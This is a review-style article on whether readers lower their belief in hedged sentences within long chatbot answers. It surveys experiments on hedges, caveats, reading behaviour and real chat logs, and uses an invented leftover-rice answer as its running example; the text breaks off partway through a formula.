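# Do readers discount hedged sentences in long AI-written answers?

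## What a hedge is and how discounting is measured

A hedge is wording that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a question in several paragraphs, and some sentences are less reliable than others. A chatbot may hedge the doubtful ones. This practice rests on the assumption that readers will believe the hedged sentences somewhat less and go on believing the others. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and science communication have tested parts of that assumption, but seldom on long answers with hedges scattered through them.

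Here is an invented example. Someone asks how long leftover rice keeps, and a chatbot replies:

> Dry rice carries spores of a soil bacterium, *Bacillus cereus*. The spores survive boiling. In cooked rice left on the counter they germinate and multiply. The bacteria release a toxin that causes vomiting. Reheating the rice does not destroy the toxin. Rice spread on a shallow tray cools faster than rice left in the pot. Refrigeration slows the bacteria. Refrigerated rice will probably keep for four days. Frozen rice keeps for several months. I'm not sure, but a little vinegar seems to slow the bacteria further.

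If the hedges work as intended, the reader accepts eight of the ten sentences and is less confident in the claims about four days and vinegar. Unfortunately, the four-day sentence, which is hedged with "probably", gives the number the reader wanted.

### Hedges, caveats and disclaimers

Eight sentences in the rice answer are plain, meaning they state a claim with no marker of doubt or confidence. The other two contain lexical hedges, which are words or phrases inside the sentence that express doubt, such as "probably", "I'm not sure, but" and "seems".

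Linguists divide lexical hedges further. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) follows a 1982 account by Prince and colleagues, in which approximators such as "sort of" make the content of a claim less exact, while shields such as "I think" change how strongly the speaker commits to it. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) adds evidential markers such as "I heard", which indicate the source of the information and can strengthen or weaken a claim. The type of hedge affects what a measurement of discounting compares. Changing "four days" to "about four days" makes the claim looser and easier to get right, so a sensible reader might believe it more. Adding "probably" lowers only the commitment, so the measurement compares belief in the same claim with and without the hedge.

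Researchers disagree on which words count as hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "likely", "might", "perhaps" and "seem", among other words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on the tone of AI explanations, uses "likely" and "suggests" in its neutral versions and reserves "might" and "possibly" for the hedged ones. Comparing those two versions means comparing strong hedges with mild ones, which will tend to show a smaller effect than a comparison with a sentence that has no hedge.

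A caveat is a whole sentence or passage that states a limit or doubt about a claim. The rice answer has none, but adding "Health agencies in different countries give different storage times" after the four-day sentence would give it one. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) calls this discourse-based hedging and gives the example of a note that a result might be unreliable because the sample was small.

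A disclaimer is a general warning about the system or the whole answer, such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window. It applies equally to the boiling sentence and the vinegar sentence, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, coded disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty as separate features in 489,283 real exchanges, although their disclaimer category also includes conditions and limits on a particular response.

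Real wording often mixes these forms. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, wrote low-confidence versions of three chatbot answers. One was a short physics calculation that ended with a warning of possible "disagreement in the math world" and advice to double-check. That ending is a caveat that covers the whole calculation and contains a lexical hedge ("may"). If readers became more doubtful, nobody could tell which part of the wording caused it.

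### Belief, trust, reliance and verification

Studies of hedging measure at least four different things, and their summaries often run them together.

Belief is how likely a reader thinks a claim is to be true. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues came close to measuring it directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Warren and colleagues used a five-point scale from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate". Both ratings apply to the whole answer, so neither method would give a figure for the four-day sentence alone.

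Trust is an attitude toward the system or source. Warren and colleagues measured it with a separate question, "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?" A reader can believe the vinegar claim less and still trust the chatbot more because it flags its doubtful claims.

Reliance is what the reader does with the answer, such as whether she eats the rice on day four. Experimenters usually measure it by recording whether a participant's final decision matches the AI's answer. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Agreement is a rough measure because people can reach the same answer on their own. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave participants yes-or-no medical questions. Participants who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw unhedged answers.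 Only the difference of about 22 points can be attributed to the AI's influence.

Verification is checking a claim against something other than the answer, such as a link or a search. The measured rate depends heavily on who does the counting. In the raw data of Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link on roughly a third of the questions but reported using the links on about two thirds, perhaps because some of them counted reading the link titles. Verification is even harder to measure in records of real conversations. Biswas and Lin could see only what a user typed next, so "Are you sure?" counts as checking even though it goes back to the same chatbot, and a user counts as accepting the answer if they check it in a browser tab and then carry on.

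A hedge can affect some of these outcomes and barely change others. In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, one group saw half of the AI's answers open with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems" instead of a bare "Yes" or "No". Agreement fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, confidence in the AI's answers fell from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5, and the wish to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness hardly changed (3.90 against 3.86), so a researcher who collected only those ratings would have concluded that the hedges had no effect.

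Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found a different split with 192 participants and similar medical questions. When they coloured the individual words a model was unsure of, agreement with the AI rose from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no significant change in link-clicking. When they attached uncertainty scores to steps in the reasoning, link-clicking fell from 55.7% to 31.8% and agreement did not change. Colours and scores are not worded hedges, which may have effects in different directions. Still, these results are a good reason not to infer how much readers verify an answer from how much they rely on it.

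Some studies ask people to rate how confident a writer sounds, which is different from measuring whether they believe the claim themselves. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) deliberately separated the two in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely *Sonia* thinks rain is. A participant who saw black clouds outside could answer 20 for Sonia and 90 for herself without contradiction. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) used ratings from 0 to 10 of how "assertive" an AI explanation is, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had 129 judges compare pairs of texts and mark which one stated the same claim more confidently. Such ratings show that people understand a hedge when their attention is directed to it. Discounting requires that understanding,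 but a reader can notice the doubt in "will probably keep for four days" and still believe the claim as firmly as if it had no hedge.

### Local discount and spillover

Two quantities capture what hedges do to belief. The local discount concerns the hedged claim itself:

*local discount = belief in the claim when plain − belief in the same claim when hedged*

Suppose one group of readers gets the rice answer with the sentence "Refrigerated rice will keep for four days" and another group gets it with "probably" added to that sentence. If the first group rates the claim at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the second rates it at 65, the local discount is the difference, 15 points.

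Spillover concerns the plain sentences around it:

*spillover = belief in a plain sentence when no other sentence is hedged − belief in it when others are*

The sentence about frozen rice is plain in every version. If readers rate it at 80 when the whole answer is plain and at 75 when other sentences contain hedges, the spillover is 5, meaning that some of the doubt has spread to the plain sentence. If the rating rises to 84 instead, the spillover is minus 4. Ratings could rise because readers may take the missing hedge as a sign that the sentence is safe, much as unlabelled content can seem more accurate when other content carries warnings. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, calls this the implied truth effect and reports a participant's worry that readers would assume the unhighlighted text was fine.

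Both measures need a plain version as the baseline, and many experiments lack one or do not use it. Warren and colleagues compared responses marked high-confidence with responses marked low-confidence and found accuracy ratings of 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale, a gap of about 4 points out of 100. Some of that gap may come from the high-confidence marker raising belief, so it is not a local discount, and most of the markers were labels or percentages anyway. Length can also distort the comparison. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when they did not make it more accurate. A caveat lengthens an answer, so the added words could offset some of the drop in belief that its content causes.

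There are three views of how readers respond to hedges. On the discounting view, readers lower their belief in the hedged claims but not in the rest, so the local discount should be positive and spillover near zero. On the passing-over view, readers of a long answer overlook the hedges and believe hedged and plain sentences alike, so the local discount should be near zero. On the lowered-trust view, hedges make readers doubt the whole answer, including the plain sentences that are correct, so spillover should be positive.

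The table applies the numbers above to all ten sentences of the rice answer, two of which are hedged, and shows how belief changes compared with a version that has no hedges.

| What readers do | Each hedged sentence | Each plain sentence | Average over ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only the hedged sentences | −15 | 0 | −3 |
| Doubt the plain sentences too | −15 | −5 | −7 |
| Believe the plain sentences more | −15 | +4 | +0.2 |
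| Pass over the hedges | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A spillover of 5 points on each of eight unhedged sentences removes 40 points of belief in total, while a local discount of 15 on each of the two hedged claims removes 30. The bottom two rows show readers who distinguish sharply between hedged and unhedged sentences and readers who don't notice the hedges. If people judge an answer by something like the average of its sentences, both give it practically the same overall rating. This makes the literature harder to interpret, because only ratings of separate sentences can distinguish the two kinds of reader.

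### Why a long answer is a harder test

Most of these difficulties disappear when the answer is one line long. If the chatbot had replied only "Probably four days", the hedge would have applied to the whole answer. The reader could hardly have missed the word "probably", and there would have been no neighbouring sentence for them to doubt because of it.

A long answer contains many claims, some of which deserve more belief than others, and a single verdict on the whole answer can't show which. A confidence percentage for the whole answer is also ambiguous. Some people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took it as the chance that the response was correct, and others took it as the share of the response that was accurate. For the rice answer, "30% confident" would mean on the first reading that the answer is probably wrong, and on the second that three out of ten sentences are right. A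 hedge inside a sentence avoids this ambiguity if the reader applies it only to the right claim.

People also read long answers selectively. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily chatbot users to think aloud while reading AI-written biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations, and to highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Participants doubted single words, sentences, whole passages and the links between statements. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely checked it claim by claim; they preferred to have it regenerated or summarised, compare another model's version, or drop it. Exact dates and figures were often enough to make them suspicious, so readers do not fully believe every unhedged sentence to begin with. The group was tiny and was told to look for uncertainty, so ordinary readers presumably look less hard.

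Selective reading also makes an average discount ambiguous on its own. A local discount of 15 could mean that all readers lower their belief by 15 points, or that half lower it by 30 and the other half don't notice the word "probably". In the second case, the discounting view would be right about half of the readers and the passing-over view about the rest.

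## The case that readers discount hedged claims

The view that readers discount hedged claims starts from how people interpret hedges in conversation. If a friend says that a shop is "probably" open, a careful listener phones before driving there. The friend never said that the shop might be closed, but the listener assumes she would have said "it's open", which is shorter and more useful, if she knew it was.

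### The inference from weaker wording

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners expect a speaker to say as much as she can vouch for, and look for a reason when she says less. A reader can apply the same reasoning to the chatbot's statement that refrigerated rice "will probably keep for four days". The chatbot didn't use "probably" for frozen rice, so she infers that the evidence for four days is weaker than the evidence for the frozen-rice claim. The frozen-rice sentence has no hedge to explain, so she has no new reason to doubt it. The view therefore predicts that readers will discount the hedged sentence, with little effect on how much they trust the others.

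The inference works only if readers treat a plain sentence as the stronger option. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, tested this with an imaginary conversation in a pub. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says "I am not certain" that another town is 50 miles away. In the first study 94% of participants thought Alfred was the more confident speaker, and in the second 99% did. Alfred also came out ahead, by 58% to 42%, when Bruno said "I am certain". Teigen and Juanchich suggest that people accept plain statements by default, and that mentioning certainty at all hints that somebody might disagree.

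Participants also said what they thought each man meant. For Alfred's plain "50 miles", 63% chose "exactly" and 32% chose "around". For Bruno's "not certain" version, 3% chose "exactly" and 61% chose "around". Other participants learned that the true distances were 40 or 60 miles, and they rated Bruno's estimate as much more correct than Alfred's (5.28 versus 2.26 on a seven-point scale). "I am not certain" literally weakens only the speaker's commitment, but these readers also took it to mean that the number was approximate. A reader of the rice answer might likewise end up fairly sure that rice keeps for *about* four days. Asking her how likely the four-day claim is to be true might not reveal that she had taken the hedge into account.

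For readers to discount a hedged claim, they must also think that the writer hedged because of the evidence. A doctor who hedges for fear of a lawsuit gives her patient no reason to doubt the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants in their two hedging groups why the AI expressed uncertainty. A majority, 102, said that it couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found nothing or had found sources that disagreed. Another ten thought the question was hard. A few suspected that the AI was avoiding liability, or that its makers had barred it from giving medical advice. So most participants attributed the hedge to the evidence, at least when asked to explain it.

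### How much doubt a word conveys

A reader who draws the inference still has to decide how much to doubt the claim. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by the epidemiologist Kucharski, describes an online quiz in which people gave a probability from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) analyses the answers of 5,174 people. The last column shows how far each hedge falls below "will happen", the phrase closest to an unhedged statement.

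| Phrase | Average | Middle 80% of answers | Points below "will happen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will happen | 97.6 | 91 to 100 | |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 75 to 95 | 12 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 60 to 85 | 25 |
| Probable | 71.4 | 60 to 85 | 26 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 25 to 80 | 41 |
| May happen | 41.9 | 20 to 60 | 56 |

Hardly anyone thinks "likely" means the same as "will happen". About nine in ten people give "likely" a probability of 85% or below, and about nine in ten give "will happen" 91% or above. If readers adopted the probability that a word suggests to them, "probable" would produce a local discount of about 26 points and "may" one of about 56.

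Readers would differ a lot, though. Roughly one person in ten puts "likely" at 60% or lower and another one in ten puts it at 85% or higher, so the same word could lower one reader's confidence in a claim by about 40 points and another's by 15. Answers for "realistic possibility" run from 25% to 80%, although the official British definition is 40% to 50%. The quiz did not include "possible" on its own, but the nearest phrases, "may", "might" and "could happen", all have a median of 40%. When Kucharski asked people whether "could" or "might" conveyed the higher probability, they split almost evenly.

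It also matters whether a writer calls something likely or calls its opposite unlikely. In the quiz, people put "likely" at about 73% on average and "unlikely" at 19%, which add up to about 92% instead of the 100% expected if the words were exact opposites. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) cites work from 1967 that found a similar gap, with "quite likely" averaging 79% and "quite unlikely" 11%. A chatbot that calls leftovers "likely to be safe" therefore conveys about a 73% chance that they are safe, while "unlikely to be unsafe" conveys about 81%.

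The people who made these judgments chose to take a quiz about phrases, saw each phrase in isolation, and were mostly native English speakers. Even so, Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, removes extreme answers in case somebody misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". A reader of the rice answer isn't asked to turn "probably" into a number, and she may already know something about rice. The 26 points are better read as the doubt an attentive reader could take from "probably" than as a forecast of what she will believe.

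The opening words of a very short AI answer can almost entirely determine whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a language model's answer to a trivia question, depending on how the answer began. The share was 96% for "I am certain it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" got only 52%, less than the 68% for the neutral "I would answer it's", so some phrases that profess confidence seem to work as hedges. All the shares are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so only the large gaps mean much. A one-line answer also gives people little to go on besides its opening.

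### Caveats in science news

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested caveats in texts several sentences long. Each participant read nine short news stories adapted from press releases, including one reporting that extra testosterone reduces empathy. Three stories had no caveat. Three ended with a general caveat, such as that the scientists "emphasize the need for more research before generalizing their results". The other three ended with a specific caveat, which added a reason, such as that the task was quite simple and had missed other components of mind reading. After each story, 83 participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident the researchers were in their findings, and another 81 rated how interesting the story was.

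General caveats lowered the confidence ratings by 13.6 points and specific ones by 18.9. Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. It was 0.90 for general caveats and 1.18 for specific ones. With a *d* of 1.18, a randomly chosen rating of a story with a specific caveat would be lower than a randomly chosen rating of a story with no caveat about 80% of the time. Interest ratings differed by less than half a point, and the data were more than eight times as probable assuming caveats had no effect on interest as assuming they had one.

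Two further groups of 99 people answered different questions about the same stories. Ratings of how cautious the researchers were rose from 41 without a caveat to 57 with a general one and 62 with a specific one. Ratings of how easy the story was to understand stayed at 81 or 82 in all three cases. The fear of confusing or boring readers, which leads some science writers to leave out caveats, seems misplaced.

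In the next experiment, Bott and colleagues wrote sentences that only sounded like caveats. In the testosterone story, "One caveat to the findings" was that the hormone also increased activity in a brain region called the fusiform face area, which has no bearing on the conclusion. Other stories presented the same kind of fact as "an exciting development". The meaningless caveats lowered perceived confidence by 6.3 points compared with no caveat, and by 7.5 points compared with the exciting version. They give a *d* of 0.21 for the first gap, which looks low given that they report 0.46 for the second and 0.36 for a 5.3-point gap in the first experiment. In points, the meaningless caveats had nearly half the effect of the general ones.

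Readers were therefore responding partly to the signal itself, whatever came after it. This supports the discounting view, because even someone who skims or doesn't understand the reason for a caveat may register the doubt. It also means a chatbot could lower belief in a sound claim by attaching an empty warning to it.

The experiments made the caveats easy to notice. Participants clicked through each story in five blocks on separate screens, and in the first two experiments the caveat always came in the last block, just before the question. Everyone read some stories with caveats and some without, which made the contrast clearer. The researchers also removed trials in which a participant got a memory question wrong (9% in the first experiment and 12% in the second), so the averages leave out many of the least attentive readers.

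A bigger limitation is that participants rated the researchers' confidence, not their own belief. Bott and colleagues expect belief to follow perceived confidence, and cite earlier work by Adams and others in which words like "may" in a headline changed whether readers thought one thing caused another. Teigen and Juanchich cite a 2020 study by van der Bles and colleagues that fits even better with the view that readers discount hedged claims. In that study, expressing uncertainty about an estimate in words lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

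In their last experiment, Bott and colleagues asked 29 journalism students which of 16 press releases deserved a news story. Neither a strongly worded caveat nor a "may" in the headline changed their choices. The students judged newsworthiness rather than truth, and nobody asked them how confident the researchers seemed, so this result is weak evidence for or against discounting.

### Hedges at the start of AI answers

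Kim and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of hedging phrases in AI answers. Each of the 404 participants answered eight medical questions and could use any resource. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and another saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but it seems like") just as often.

| Group | Final answer matches the AI's | Final answer is correct |
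|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, both by statistically significant amounts. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was significant. Accuracy rose partly because the study's AI was wrong half the time, so relying on it less helped participants. Participants without AI were still slightly more accurate than those who saw first-person hedges, so some overreliance remained.

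Group averages only roughly measure how much readers discount a hedged answer, because half the answers in the hedged groups were plain. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and plain answers within each group, and the pattern reversed. Agreement fell significantly, from 84.7% to 70.9%, when an answer had an impersonal hedge, but the fall from 79.5% to 73.4% with a first-person hedge was not significant. Confidence in the AI's answer fell significantly in both groups, by 0.44 on a five-point scale for first-person hedges and 0.30 for impersonal ones. A direct test between the two hedged groups found no significant difference in agreement, so the group averages don't establish that "I'm not sure" affects readers more than "it's not clear".

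Each hedge also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so agreement could have dropped partly because readers had to work out which way the AI leaned. In the rice answer, "probably" doesn't replace any other words.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

*"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017) distinguishes internal uncertainty, which comes from a speaker's lack of knowledge ("I am uncertain"), from external uncertainty, which comes from the world ("it is uncertain"). Participants in the AI experiment picked up on this difference. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or the difficulty of the question (51.5% against 41.3%).

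Claims of certainty usually carry more weight in the impersonal form ("It is certain") than in the personal form ("I am certain"). Teigen and Juanchich had participants compare two climate scientists predicting a rise in sea level, one of whom claimed to be certain while the other simply stated the prediction. 69% of participants chose the scientist who said "It is certain" over the one who made the plain prediction, but only 42% did so when the scientist said "I am certain". The results were almost the same for an election forecast (70% and 42%), but the pronoun made no difference for driving distances. An earlier paper, *Variants of verbal uncertainty* by Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, found that people judged impersonal predictions more informative than personal ones. Teigen and Juanchich also report that, in experiments from 2017, personal certainty counted for more when it came from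 an expert, and impersonal certainty when it came from a non-expert.

If doubt works like certainty, "it's not clear" should lower belief more than "I'm not sure". The answer-by-answer figures for agreement fit that prediction, but the group averages don't. Each result has a plausible explanation. "It's not clear" suggests that nobody knows, which is a good reason to doubt the claim, while "I'm not sure" suggests that this AI doesn't know but another source might, which is a good reason to look elsewhere. Which phrase lowers belief more probably depends on whether readers see a chatbot as an expert, and Kim and colleagues did not vary that.

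### A larger test with a smaller effect

In a paper published in October 2026, Warren and colleagues tested 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant had to look for at least 30 seconds at a screenshot of a single question and a short answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw no indicator, others saw only source icons, and the rest saw high or low confidence shown by a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence next to the source icons. For the snake plant, the low-confidence sentence was a warning that few sources gave the same instructions.

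The gap in accuracy ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence cues, 3.77 against 3.62 out of 5, is small beside the spread of individual ratings. The standard deviations were 0.896 and 0.922, which pool to 0.909, so

*d = (3.77 − 3.62) / 0.909 ≈ 0.17*

A randomly chosen participant who saw the low-confidence cue would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gap did not vary significantly between the four kinds of cue, so there is no sign that sentences worked better than labels or percentages.

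This is a small effect for such a large difference in stated confidence, so participants clearly did not adopt the chatbot's confidence as their own. But the label under an answer affected them about as much as whether the answer was correct, even though they could judge the content for themselves. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence cue and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one, a difference with a *d* of 0.11. They suggest that readers judge a confident error more harshly because it breaks an expectation. That may be right, but high-confidence cues had also tended to raise opinions of the chatbot beforehand, so those readers'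 trust had more room to drop. Either explanation would mean that readers had taken some notice of the cue.

### Longer texts

The clearest evidence for discounting comes from short texts with hard-to-miss cues. Kim and colleagues put the hedge in the opening words of an answer that participants needed for their task. They also excluded 252 of 656 responses for failing attention and data-quality checks. Warren and colleagues put most of their cues just below a short answer and made all participants wait. Studies that used longer documents found weaker effects.

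Bott and colleagues ran one experiment with complete press releases and their caveats. The caveats still made the researchers seem less confident, but the effect (*d* = 0.36) was less than half as large as with the short stories. Length may not be the cause, because the stories and caveats were also different and the participants were all 25 or younger. Participants also thought researchers were more confident when the story was simple and appealing (*d* = 0.40). Chatbots usually write clearly, which may counteract the effect of their caveats.

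Béchard, Kimmerle and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Information Presentation and Cognitive Dissonance*, found that describing the limitations of research did not, overall, make readers rate its findings as more tentative. They gave 259 university-educated North Americans a summary of research on bicycle helmet laws and required them to spend at least 70 seconds reading it. Half the participants got a version with a paragraph on the studies' limitations, such as missing control groups, and a logo to draw attention to it. Béchard and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to protect the opinions they already hold. The paragraph was also technical and came before the key messages, and each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two.

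The grammar of a hedge may also matter. Bott and colleagues wrote all the caveats in their short stories as direct statements. They suspect that a caveat in a subordinate clause, such as "Although this was only a pilot study", would have less effect because readers process background information less deeply, but they did not test this. None of these experiments measured belief in individual claims within a long answer that hedged only some of them. In the rice answer, "probably" is a single word in the eighth of ten sentences, and the reader can skip it while looking for the number.

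## The case that readers pass over hedges

Someone who asks how long leftover rice keeps wants a number. She gets ten sentences about spores, toxins and trays, skims to "four days", and closes the chat. On the view that readers pass over hedges, people usually read long answers this way, and "probably" has no effect on them.

On this view, readers can understand hedges and still pass over them. Suppose a chatbot tells a reader that rice will probably keep in the fridge for four days. If a researcher asked her what "probably" meant, she would explain that the chatbot wasn't certain. But a long answer gives her little reason to use that knowledge. She needs the number to answer her question and can do without "probably", so she remembers a gist such as "rice, fridge, four days", which leaves out how sure the chatbot was.

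This view is consistent with the sizeable effects of hedges in short texts, where participants could hardly miss them. The disagreement is about whether readers pass over a hedge in the middle of a long answer when nobody has told them to look for one.

### How much of an answer people read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded which words people read in chatbot answers. They recruited 300 native English speakers, who compared pairs of answers averaging about 135 words each and chose the more helpful one. The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what a participant had uncovered and for how long.

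Participants spent at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the answers. They also read some of the other 45%, because words like "the" take less time than that. People rarely skipped words near the start of an answer and skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often make up their minds partway through. Both hedges in the rice answer come in its last three sentences.

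Choosing between two answers is an unusual task, though, since a participant can stop reading as soon as one of them looks worse. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. In the study, 59 workers from an online marketplace for small tasks picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked chatbots at least three questions, while a webcam estimated where they were looking. On average, they paid the most attention to the early part of an answer. They soon reached the end of short answers and went back over what they had read, but spent more of their time near the beginning of longer ones.

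Some participants read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer at all. Barely reading is probably more common than in these data, because Chang and colleagues dropped 24 of their original 83 workers after checking for too little gaze on the text and for weak summaries of the conversation. The remaining workers had to rate every answer, which gave them more reason to read than most chatbot users have.

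People can also fail to take in text that they have worked on for some time. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TraceMind*, asked 62 people to write an announcement or a roommate advertisement with the help of GPT-5.4, which took about 22 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, the participants answered four-option questions about the facts in their own final drafts. They got 74.2% of 1,187 questions right. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If people who didn't know a fact chose at random, the share they really knew, *k*, satisfies

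*k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.742*

which gives *k* ≈ 0.66. On that assumption, participants had not taken in about a third of the facts they were tested on. None of the questions concerned hedges, but a reader who misses a time or a place could easily miss a "probably".

Skimming supports the view that readers pass over hedges less than it seems to. A reader who never gets to the sentence about vinegar misses the claim as well as the hedge, so she doesn't come to believe it. For the view to be right, readers must take in "four days" but miss the doubt expressed three words earlier, and evidence that people skip the ends of answers can't show that this happens.

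### Whether the eye skips "may"

Eye-movement research gives some reason to think that readers miss single words. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds and then jump seven to nine letters ahead, according to *EMTeC* (2024), which presents recordings of people reading machine-generated texts. Whether the eyes stop on a word depends partly on how common, predictable and long it is. In *TURead* (2023), a study of Turkish readers, participants reading aloud skipped a target word 964 times, and 790 of those skips were of short words. "May" and "might" are short and common, so the eyes should often jump over them. "Probably" is harder to miss because it has eight letters.

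However, readers can skip a word because they have already recognised it in their peripheral vision. A reader whose eyes jump over "may" in a recording could therefore still have understood it. A long look at the word also wouldn't prove that she became less confident in the claim.

No study seems to have tracked readers' eyes over the hedges in AI answers. Suitable recordings may already exist in *EMTeC* and in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues. The latter contains laboratory eye-tracking of people reading chatbot answers, so researchers could check how long they spent on each hedge. The webcam recordings are less promising because, as de Langis and colleagues point out, webcams are usually too imprecise to capture the small eye movements of reading.

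### Hedges as invisible words

Linguists already suspected in the 1990s that people overlook hedges. In *Intensifiers and hedges in questionnaire items and the lexical invisibility hypothesis*, Low (1996) had undergraduates at York think aloud as they answered questionnaires. The lexical invisibility hypothesis is that respondents usually don't notice hedges or extreme intensifiers, and therefore don't respond to them. Hyland (2000) extended it to Cantonese-speaking students reading academic English. The students noticed boosters (words of certainty such as "clearly") more than hedges, and mostly judged how sure a writer was from the other words in the sentence.

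Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović (2026), in *Learners’ Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse*, ran a similar test with 91 agriculture students in Belgrade. The students read 15 English sentences and judged whether the writer of each was completely certain, fairly sure or uncertain. They were right 73% of the time for sentences with boosters, 53% for sentences with markers of probability, and 31% for sentences with markers of possibility. Students who had taken a course that covered hedges did no better than the others.

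Students may have scored high on boosters without noticing them. A student who ignored both hedges and boosters and assumed that writers are certain would get every booster sentence right and every hedged sentence wrong. For one booster sentence, 79% of students correctly answered "completely certain", but only about 40% could then name a word they had based that answer on.

The results for hedges are mixed. Across the 11 hedged sentences, about one judgment in five was "completely certain", as if the hedge were absent. For the hedge "potential", 54% of students thought the author was completely certain, and fewer than one in five picked out the word. But for most of the hedged sentences, a majority could point to the hedge. In one case about three quarters found it, but only 5% gave the expected answer, "uncertain", and most chose "fairly sure". Those students noticed the hedge but took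 it to express less doubt than the researchers had intended.

Most of the students had basic or intermediate English, and those with better English scored higher, so native speakers would presumably do better. But the task was much easier than reading a chatbot's answer, because students saw one sentence at a time and were asked directly about certainty. Đorđević and colleagues also describe a 2005 study by Lewin in which doctoral students looked for toned-down claims in research texts. The doctoral students' choices matched linguists' lists of hedges better than the choices of the texts' own writers did, so readers can evidently find hedges when asked to look for them.

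### How often chatbots hedge

Readers may also learn to ignore hedges because they see so many. Biswas and Lin found wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "may be", in 62% of the answers they searched from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Among ChatGPT answers whose model type they could identify, the share was 46.7% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 37.1% for other models. The answers came from conversations that users shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025, so newer models may hedge more or less.

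The counts are rough. A person checked about 20 answers that the search had flagged and found that only 72% actually expressed uncertainty. If the same error rate applied to Grok, its 62% would fall to about 45%, plus whatever the search missed.

If roughly half of all answers contain a hedge, readers can't infer much about which answers to doubt from seeing one. They could still use it to identify which sentence to doubt. An answer counted as hedged whether it contained one "may" or twenty. Hedges in one sentence out of ten remain informative, but if a chatbot puts "may" in every other sentence, its readers have a good reason to stop paying attention to the word.

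### What users type after a hedged answer

The largest body of evidence on hedges in everyday use is the same set of 489,283 pairs, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from the publicly shared conversations and from ChatGPT conversations collected with users' consent. A language model sorted the user messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users accepted the answer in 71.3% of these, meaning that they carried on without visibly questioning it. In the other 28.7%, they checked it, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it by disputing it or offering a correction.

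Biswas and Lin compared answers with and without uncertainty wording using a relative risk ratio. For checking, it is

*ratio = (checks per acceptance after hedged answers) / (checks per acceptance after other answers)*

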